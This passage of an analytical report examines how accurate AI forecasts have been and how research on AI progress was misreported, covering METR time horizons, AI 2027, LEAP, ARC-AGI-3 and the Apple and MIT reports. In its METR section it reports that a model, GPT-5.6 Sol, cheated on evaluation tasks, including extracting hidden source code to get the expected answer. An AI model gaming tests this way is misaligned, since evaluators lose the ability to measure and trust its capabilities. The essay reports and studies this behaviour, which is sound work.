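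*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) relied partly on forecasters' records in favoring the superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophic risk over the experts' higher ones. It did so for three reasons: people with low estimates were better at predicting what others would say, people with high estimates showed signs of a pessimistic bias, and the "scant" evidence on past accuracy favored superforecasters. Some of that evidence came from a survey about the effects of development programs, in which superforecasters were better than academics at estimating ranges. The XPT is a more relevant test, and the two groups were about equally accurate in it, which weakens the third reason but not the other two.

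The test may also have been too crude to detect a correlation. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and a set that small measures skill only roughly. The superforecasters mostly doubted that AGI would kill everyone, however soon it came, so their poor record at forecasting AI test results does not show that their extinction estimates are too low.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. Naming a judge avoids disputes over how to define AGI, but it makes the result depend on one philosopher's opinion.

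### A survey of 421 forecasters

The AI Digest, an online publication about AI, asked people to forecast how AI would progress by the end of 2025. It recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and 421 took part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

The forecasters were not typical of the public or even of AI researchers. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If enthusiasm or fear makes people overestimate AI, we would expect this group to have overestimated it badly.

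| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
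| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterward, and these errors partly offset each other in the overall median of 40%.

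Some forecasters underestimated the reported Cybench scores because they expected AI companies to keep quiet about high ones, since skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. Others didn't extend the existing trend. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. According to Epoch AI, all the models it had tested could together solve 87% of the problems, so a single model was unlikely to reach the forecast 88%.

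More than a third of the forecasters also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Averaged across the five tests, 81% of these ranges contained it, almost exactly the share expected from a calibrated group. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue did. But all the ranges for a question are scored against the same result, so these percentages check calibration on only a handful of outcomes.

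Some of the revenue error came from the survey itself. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion used an OpenAI number from August 2024, and by the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold, to $30.4 billion. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

Forecasters overestimated public concern about threefold. Some of those who gave the highest forecasts expected job losses and fears about safety to change public opinion within the year.

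The forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are. They gave a 60% chance to a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasters' average Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than if they had said 50% each time. Three ratings are a very small sample, and each depends on OpenAI's judgment of its own product.

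People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly less accurately, on average, than people who expected them later, but the difference could easily be chance. This isn't very surprising, because two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what the scores mean, as the forecaster Eli Lifland and the entrepreneur Ege Erdil do. Erdil has argued that AGI is decades away, while Lifland's median at one point was 2031. So a good record of predicting benchmark scores is weak evidence that somebody's AGI date is right.

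### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*AI 2027* describes a path to superintelligence by the end of 2027 and contains many claims that people can check along the way. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), written by the scenario's own authors, found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. This figure measures speed, not the share of predictions that came true. For example, if a quantity took eight months to reach a level it reaches in six in the scenario, the pace is 75%.

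Some predictions were much more accurate than others. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, a little above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October rather than in June, as predicted.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors, who were grading their own predictions, combined them by category first so that computing power would not dominate, and got between 58% and 66%. It is reassuring that they led with this lower result. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check, was more favorable and found that the predictions for August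 2025 came true in September.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% to project future dates. The new estimate covers a different set of predictions from the old one, because the project had dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had turned out far too high. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress sped up.

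The scenario also had clear misses by mid-2026. It predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and prioritize computing power, but its authors see no sign of this. Their largest numerical error was overestimating public attention to AI, as the AI Digest's forecasters also did. They suspect that the poll they chose is a poor measure, since people seem to talk about AI more than they did a year ago.

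The scenario describes a single path, so its writers may not have thought it the most likely one. Lifland, who co-wrote it, says his median date for an AI that could outperform the best human programmers was 2030. The team's model gave December 2028, and the scenario used March 2027. Lifland therefore expected slower progress than the scenario describes, and it would be unfair to grade him as though he had forecast its dates.

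The next big test is the arrival of an "automated coder", which would come in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace. The scenario defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Outsiders may struggle to tell when a company has reached that point.

The AI Futures Project's staff did well in the AI Digest survey. Three who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their worst errors relative to other forecasters' came from expecting too much progress on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. Lifland kept his own place on the leaderboard anonymous because he decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method.

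### Experts who expected less

LEAP's experts expected too little progress on at least one question. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" AI progress.

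That conclusion is probably right, but this result is weaker evidence for it than the percentages make it seem. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the set had 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 raised the total solved by AI systems from three to five.

An influential earlier model also underestimated the pace of progress. The forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, had used trends in spending, hardware and algorithms to estimate when transformative AI would become affordable. According to Scott Alexander's review, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when they improved by about 200%.

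Over five years, algorithms become about 3.7 times as efficient if they improve by 30% a year, and 243 times as efficient if they improve by 200% a year, which means tripling annually. The assumed rate alone was enough to make the date from Cotra's elaborate model much too late. Alexander says she had admitted that she was least certain about this number.

These errors are evidence against the idea that everyone who studies AI exaggerates its progress. Money and attention may still lead some people to predict early dates. Testing that requires looking at forecasts by the people with the most to gain.

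### Company leaders and skeptics

Many company forecasts can't be checked because they leave out a date, a probability or a definition. The table gives verdicts as of October 2026 on statements that appear in Gizmodo, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), and the Forecasting Research Institute's report on LEAP.

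| Who and when | Claim | Definition given | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, late 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025 | None | Wrong |
| Elon Musk, late 2024 | AI "100%" certain to exceed all humans combined by 2030 | None | Open |
| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 | The quoted words | Open |
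| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Share of code | Wrong |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Open |
| Sam Altman, early 2025 | AGI will "probably get developed" before President Trump's term ends | None | Open, and hard to score |
| Sam Altman, undated | Ten-person companies worth a billion dollars "pretty soon" | Clear, but no deadline | Too vague |
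| Mark Zuckerberg, 2025 | Superintelligence is "in sight" | None | Too vague |
| Demis Hassabis, by mid-2026 | About a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 | None | Open |
| Andrej Karpathy, by mid-2026 | AGI about a decade away | None | Open |
| Marc Benioff, 2025 | Hype about AGI is a kind of "hypnosis" | None | Not a forecast |

Musk missed his earlier date for AGI, and by mid-2026 the scorecard listed his forecast as the end of that year. His "100%" for 2030 would receive an infinite penalty under logarithmic scoring if it proved wrong.

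Amodei's prediction about code is hard to judge. Redwood Research wrote in late 2025 that, as far as it knew, AI had not reached the predicted 90%, but it called the situation complicated. AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers committed, yet the engineers reported working only 20% to 40% faster. So even if the forecast had been correct, readers would have learned little from it about how useful AI had become. Amodei also said that AI "may" write essentially all code by about March 2026, which can't be scored because "may" doesn't specify a probability.

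Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" is easier to score than most because the company described the system in detail. The system would outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. Redwood Research suggests calling the forecast wrong if AI clearly can't automate AI research, most remote scientific work or most office jobs by July 2027. In late 2025, Redwood put the chance of the forecast coming true at about 6%, because progress would have to be much faster than past trends.

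Anthropic gave no probability, so Redwood Research assumes about 50%, which would give Anthropic a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives. If it doesn't arrive, Redwood's 6% forecast will score 0.004, and a reader who initially trusted both equally should favor Redwood by about 65 to 35. If it does arrive, Redwood will score 0.88, and the reader should favor Anthropic by about 89 to 11. A failed forecast should therefore count against Anthropic less than its critics will probably claim, while a successful one should count strongly in its favor.

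Two of the leaders' forecasts in the table have clearly failed, and both were too early. We would expect this if incentives pull company leaders toward early dates, but two failures are weak evidence, and forecasts for nearer dates also fail sooner. A skeptic's forecast that AGI won't arrive before 2040 can't be confirmed until then, though AGI's arrival could disprove it at any time before that.

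Skeptics also often argue about methods or motives instead of dates. Marcus's objection to the *Nature* essay, that high scores don't demonstrate real-world flexibility, may be true, but it contains no dated prediction. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, has called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", which is an opinion about what companies should do. Readers could compare the two sides much more easily if skeptics said what AI will still be unable to do in two years.

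Gizmodo contrasted the leaders' claims with LEAP, writing that its experts gave rapid progress by 2030 "only a 23% chance". But each expert had guessed what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario best matched reality, so the figure is not really a probability. An expert who felt sure that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of colleagues to disagree. Gizmodo's mistake was understandable, because the Forecasting Research Institute had itself called the figure a probability before correcting its report.

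### Who keeps score of commentators

Nobody appears to have systematically scored what columnists or podcasters say about AI. The existing scorecards are informal, and in most of them people grade themselves or choose whom to grade.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, has published predictions and graded them since 2018. For example, it predicted that a backlash against data centers would affect the 2026 elections, and gave itself only partial credit when the backlash became a campaign issue. But it presents its record on a page headed "The Calls We Got Right", which mentions only its successes.

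The AI Prophecy Index, a website, tracks 56 predictions with help from AI, and sensibly warns readers to check the sources before relying on its assessments. For example, one prediction is that AI will raise researchers' productivity by 50% to 200% before full AGI arrives. The site's assessment begins with a trial from July 2025 in which AI made 16 experienced developers 19% slower, but that trial can't show whether a prediction about all the years before AGI is right.

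*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades a single June 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Of eight predictions, it marks three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The prediction it marks as wrong is that freely available models would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead. The scorecard estimates that freely available models were only three to six months behind in mid-2026, though a reader replied that the lead was still large enough to matter.

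The scorecard lists in advance what evidence would change each grade, which more forecasters should do. Some of its facts are less reliable. It reports that a survey of 2,778 AI researchers put a 50% chance on AGI by 2040, but the survey's figure was 2047. Its maker, who used Claude for much of the research, notes that concrete predictions are the easiest to grade. Scorecards therefore tend to skip the vague strategic claims that may matter most.

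A proper study of columnists would not be hard to design. Researchers could collect everything a sample of columnists wrote about AI over several years, record each claim with its date, and have people who don't know who wrote it judge whether it came true. They could then compare the columnists' accuracy with that of a simple trend extrapolation. They might also find that many columnists made no claims that could be scored, which would be useful to know.

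### Test scores and real work

Some critics say test scores exaggerate how useful AI is to people. The AI Digest survey gives them some support, since its forecasters predicted test scores much more accurately than real-world effects. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. In 2025 an AI system scored above the human experts' level on RE-Bench but could not do an AI researcher's job.

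Part of the gap exists because AI speeds up only some of the work. Suppose a programmer spends half her week writing code, and AI makes that half four times as fast. The week's work now takes 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 of a week, so she works only 1.6 times as fast overall. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, she would work only twice as fast unless it also helped with the other half.

Estimates of the actual speed-up vary widely. METR's first trial, with tools from early 2025, found that developers took longer with AI. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project cites a METR study that found developers were 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thinks these figures are too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made their coding about four times as fast.

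Anthropic's figure deserves more caution than METR's because its employees were rating their own speed with a product their employer sells. The company's survey results of 1.25 times and, within seven months, four times also aren't directly comparable, because the first is a median for 30 heavy users of its coding tool and the second is a different kind of average. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, weighed the sources and estimated a speed-up of about two times.

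Revenue is the best evidence against the objection. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in three months. Customers are spending far more than even the enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey expected. But revenue doesn't measure how much customers benefit, and some firms may be paying to experiment or to keep up with competitors.

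The objection is therefore a sound reason not to infer productivity from a test score, but real-world effects don't always lag behind forecasts. The AI Digest's forecasters underestimated revenue, and they thought OpenAI would probably not raise its rating for biological and similar risks, but it did.

The speed-up figures can be used to check Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's timeline for that forecast, Anthropic's research engineers would be working almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September. The staff's own estimate in April was ahead of that schedule, and METR's measurements were far behind it. A trial inside an AI company that randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI would show which is more accurate.

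## Six research results and how they were reported

Coverage of METR's time horizon, GPT-6 Astra's score on a test called ARC-AGI-3, and the scenario *AI 2027* tended to make AI look more capable, or AGI nearer, than the results themselves did. Coverage of LEAP's scenarios for 2030, an Apple paper on reasoning models, and an MIT group's report on companies' AI projects tended to do the opposite. All six are known for errors that arose somewhere between the original document and the headline. They can therefore show how such errors happen, but measuring how often they happen would take a random sample of stories.

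### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the time people take to do tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. It then fitted a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time people took, and the horizon is where that curve crosses 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, it was about 50 minutes. The best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

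The chart of these results became famous far outside the AI industry. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that Wall Street investors study it closely, and that it may be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart is holding up the global stock market.

The hours in METR's time-horizon chart measure how hard a task is by how long it takes a person. Many people instead read the horizon as the time an AI system can work unaided. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter told readers in *The Future of Work Just Changed* that METR measures how long AI can "stay on task" before it makes mistakes. Banyan Hill's *How AI Is Learning to Stay on the Job* described the horizon as the time a system keeps working before it "gets lost, stuck or needs help". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects this reading and adds that AI agents usually finish several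 times faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon might need only half an hour for a task that takes a person two hours. METR may have encouraged the mistake, since in 2025 it wrote of tasks that agents "can complete autonomously".

The "stay on task" newsletter also left out the failure rate. The other newsletter did mention that models fail about half the time at their horizon. Requiring a higher success rate makes the horizon much shorter. According to Every, an online publication, Anthropic's Claude Mythos has a horizon of 16 hours at 50% success but only a little over three hours at 80%. Those two points are enough to draw a curve like METR's, in which the odds of success fall steadily with the logarithm of the task's length. If the same curve held at 98% success, the horizon would be about ten minutes. METR doesn't have enough tasks to measure reliability that high, so this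 figure is only an illustration. But one of the paper's main authors, in a list of misreadings published by METR (2026), points out that some work isn't worth automating below 98% reliability.

Reports of the result also left out the kind of work it covers. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, correctly complained that social media posts applied it to tasks in general, which the paper doesn't do. According to the METR author's list, horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. Even within software, the result covers self-contained tasks with clear instructions, which METR compares to work that a new hire could do without knowing the company's code.

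Headlines usually report a single number, although METR gives a wide range. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the newer model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few difficult ones to show the limit of its abilities. The newer model was clearly better, but nobody could tell by how much, so the apparent acceleration of AI progress over those few months may have been a statistical accident.

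GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, produced the widest range. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts cheating attempts.

| What METR does with cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
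| Counts them as failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | Over 270 hours | None stated |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success assumes it could. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and judged from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

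Several news sites handled this well. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) put the uncertainty in its headline and told readers that a time horizon is not how long the model runs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gave both ends of the range and reported METR's doubts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explained how the result depends on the counting method. METR made this easy by putting all three numbers and the warning in its summary. It also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, which readers should know when a story calls the evaluation independent. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

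Errors can still enter when one outlet summarizes another. In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarized MIT Technology Review's article about the update and misreported the original chart as showing time horizons doubling every four months instead of every seven. Some newer estimates are close to four months, so the writer may have confused the two. Horizons would grow about elevenfold in two years at the slower rate and 64-fold at the faster one. Newsroom America did report that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which is an important limit of the new results.

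Critics dispute the measurement as well as the coverage. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed too few people, from too narrow a group. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested part of this objection by reanalyzing the times people took. A plausible systematic error in those times would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single model's score, although companies and reporters tend to compare the scores. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, which has not been tested.

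METR has tried to correct how the public reads the graph. Sydney Von Arx, a METR staff member, told MIT Technology Review that people read too much into it, and the journalist Derek Thompson quotes the remark in his list of myths about the graph. METR also logs its mistakes, including one in its statistical method that it fixed in March 2026.

But people can read the chart carefully and still expect fast progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, when Cotra (2026) published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the estimate had risen from about five hours to about twelve. She doesn't take the twelve hours literally, but she thinks her forecast was much too low.

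### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. On September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's context management.

The set-up, or *harness*, is the software that connects a model to the test. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the record of a long game may exceed that limit. Context management means choosing what to keep, shorten or drop. Doing this well can help a great deal in a game where the player has to remember what it tried fifty moves ago.

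OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that the test has almost nothing left to measure. That is true only in the second set-up. The foundation treats the standard score as the fair one for comparing models, because every company's model gets the same software. Astra's standard score is about twice the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored in July. The 99.9% score is more than three times as high as Claude's, but part of that difference comes from the software used in the second set-up.

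The higher score is still useful for judging what the whole system can do, since customers also use models with software around them. The Next Web overcorrected when it wrote in a headline that OpenAI's number "came from a harness, not the model". The harness can't play the games without a model, and Astra beat July's best score by a wide margin without OpenAI's harness.

The foundation had published both scores together, so there was no false number to withdraw. It also said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Within days, the Spanish newspaper Expansión still ran an article whose headline translates as "AGI has arrived", though the article included Marcus's objections. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would show that a system learns unfamiliar games well, which is some evidence of general ability but far from showing that the system can do most cognitive work.

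### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as its authors' prediction. In May 2025 the New York Times published an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out, and that of his co-author Eli Lifland was later.

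The authors chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year, which can be much earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years or never. Her median is 2030, when the total passes 50%. A story set in 2027 would describe her most likely year, but she would still see a 75% chance that AGI would come later or not at all.

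A note explaining this was added to the scenario's website in November 2025, seven months after publication. By then, Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two years, to around 2030, with a great deal of uncertainty.

News reports made the change look bigger than it was. In January 2026 the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The article compared the date in the scenario's story for AI that can write software by itself, 2027, with a new forecast of the early 2030s. Much of the "delay" already existed when the story came out, because Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman programmer was then about 2030. The AI Futures Project replied that this and similar articles contained substantial errors.

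The same confusion led to two mistaken reports, first that the authors expected superintelligence in 2027, and then that they had pushed their forecast back by several years.

A single revised year also leaves out how uncertain the authors are. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. Their calculations depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check yet. According to the METR author's list of misreadings, changing one number in the project's model, which sets how quickly time horizons speed up, can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

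### LEAP's scenarios for 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked experts what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each one in December 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average was 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress. The paper by Murphy and colleagues, released on November 10, 2025, reported these answers as the chance that each scenario would best match the world, when they were predictions of how the panelists would vote.

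Three experts with very different expectations could all answer 23%.

| Expert's own chance of rapid progress | Panelists who choose "rapid" if it happens | Panelists who choose "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 15% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

So the published 23% may overstate or understate how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. Some panelists probably answered the simpler question instead, and one of them, a superforecaster, later admitted that he had. The result is hard to interpret even with the correct wording, because the answers may mix probabilities with predicted votes.

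The institute had a good reason for its odd question, because it can count the panel's votes and score everyone's forecast against the result even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. It could also have asked for each expert's own probability.

Gizmodo repeated the institute's error and distorted the result further. Its headline was about superintelligence, which the question didn't mention. It treated the rapid scenario as a description of superintelligence, but that scenario also requires AI to write prize-winning novels and robots to fix the plumbing in any home. If AI matched professionals at all office work but robots still struggled with plumbing, the moderate scenario might fit better. Gizmodo also quoted two experts who thought AI's impact would take time to spread through the economy, although the institute had told panelists to consider only what AI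 could do, not how widely people used it.

Murphy and colleagues also misdescribed the slow scenario, writing that progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels". In the scenario itself, robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, and AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. Panelists had no lower option, so anyone who expected less had to choose "slow" as the nearest match. Some panelists, however, thought AI had already reached that level. So the 28% doesn't measure how many experts expected AI to stall.

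Readers pointed out the voting problem within days of publication, and by December 2 the institute had changed the wording in its paper and its online announcement. In the new wording, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025) used the corrected wording that month. Gizmodo's article still had the uncorrected claim in April 2026.

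The Forecasting Research Institute defended its broader conclusion that experts expect slower progress than company leaders do, because answers to several other questions support it. That defense is fair, and the correction weakens only one piece of the evidence. In 2026 the institute also asked panelists when they expected the rapid scenario to arrive, which is closer to what most readers wanted to know.

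### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Apple researchers tested *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models, or better, on the easiest versions. Reasoning models did better on the medium versions, and both kinds failed completely on the hardest. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which reasoning models failed, these models wrote fewer steps, even though they had room for more.

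The Guardian's headline said that advanced AI "suffers 'complete accuracy collapse'" on complex problems, accurately quoting the paper's own summary. Many people concluded that AI doesn't reason at all. The paper's title suggests this, but its results don't establish it. The models solved many of the puzzles and failed under particular conditions: they had to write out every move without using a computer program, and one wrong move made the whole answer wrong.

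Those conditions can produce a collapse without any sudden loss of ability. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 127 for seven and 1,023 for ten. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, regardless of the number of disks, it will complete the five-disk puzzle in about 73% of attempts, the seven-disk puzzle in 28%, and the ten-disk puzzle in about one attempt in 30,000.

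Alex Lawsen published a reply within days, with the AI model Claude Opus listed as co-author. He argued that the longest solutions wouldn't fit within the models' output limit. He also noticed that some versions of a river-crossing puzzle have no solution, yet the researchers had counted the models' answers to them as failures. When he asked models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, instead of a list of moves, they did well.

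Lawsen's objection that some puzzles were impossible is correct, and failures on those puzzles don't count against the models. The output limit of 64,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) can explain failures on the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks, which would need about 330,000 tokens at ten per move. But the models were already failing with ten disks, which would need only about 10,000. Lawsen's objections also don't explain why a model that could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi failed a solvable river puzzle that takes 11. Perhaps it had seen far more examples of the Tower of Hanoi in training. The objections don't refute Apple's finding that models perform unevenly and sometimes give up early, but that finding concerns the models of early 2025.

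People shared the reply widely as a refutation of Apple, but Lawsen later explained that he had written it partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes of its own. Someone who followed only the headlines could have concluded that Apple had proved AI can't reason, and later that an AI had refuted Apple's paper.

### The 95% of company pilots that "fail"

*The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project, stated that 95% of organizations were getting zero return from generative AI. Fortune's headline was "MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing". Technology shares fell that week, and many commentators named the report as one cause.

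The report's own figures support a less dramatic headline. They distinguish general chatbots such as ChatGPT from tools built for a particular task.

| Stage reached | General chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Organization looked into it | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Put it into successful use | 40% | 5% |

The 5% is a share of all organizations, most of which never piloted a task-specific tool. Among those that did, one in four succeeded (5 out of 20). For general chatbots, the success rate was four in five. Fortune was not solely responsible for the error, because the report's summary also described the 5% as a share of pilots.

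The researchers also defined success strictly. Users or executives had to report a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, and the researchers looked for returns six months after the pilot. A tool that saved everyone an hour a week might not qualify. According to the same report, employees at over 90% of the companies used personal AI tools for work, although only about 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription.

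The evidence was also thin for such a precise number. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 business leaders at conferences and reviewed about 300 public AI projects. They called their figures only directionally accurate. If the 5% came from the 52 organizations, it represents about three of them. Even with a random sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 16%. The project also had an interest in the result, because it develops technology for AI agents and the report recommended agents as part of the solution.

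Neither Fortune's headline nor the report's summary appears to have been corrected. Even if the 95% figure were accurate, it would be weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, because a company can fail to profit from a capable system if its staff don't know how to use it. The report attributed the failures more to how companies adopted the tools, and to the tools' inability to learn from feedback, than to the quality of the underlying models.

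### How the errors happened

The most common error was leaving out a condition, such as METR's limit to software or Apple's ban on using a program. Some reports also left out definitions, so readers couldn't know what a panelist meant by "rapid" or a manager by "success". Others replaced a range with a single number, as when they gave the year in a title instead of forecasts that stretched into the next century.

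Reporters often copied these errors from their sources. Murphy and colleagues described a predicted vote as a chance, the NANDA report described organizations as pilots, and OpenAI announced the higher of two scores without stating the condition attached to it. Checking the headline against the summary would not have exposed the mistake, because the two matched. A reporter would have had to read the survey question, the table or the scoring rule, which in LEAP's case began on page 104.

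The people who write research summaries could therefore prevent many errors more easily than reporters can. The coverage of GPT-5.6 Sol is encouraging, because METR put the range and its doubts at the top and at least three news sites repeated both. It doesn't prove the point, since a story about a cheating AI would have attracted attention however METR had written it.

Corrections mostly reached people who were already looking for them. The Forecasting Research Institute edited its paper, *AI 2027* edited its website and METR keeps a log, but none of this changes articles that news sites have already published. Researchers could at least send the correction to every outlet that had used the old figure. Reporters can avoid repeating an outdated number from an old story by checking the current version of the source first.

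## The extinction-risk coverage of September 2026

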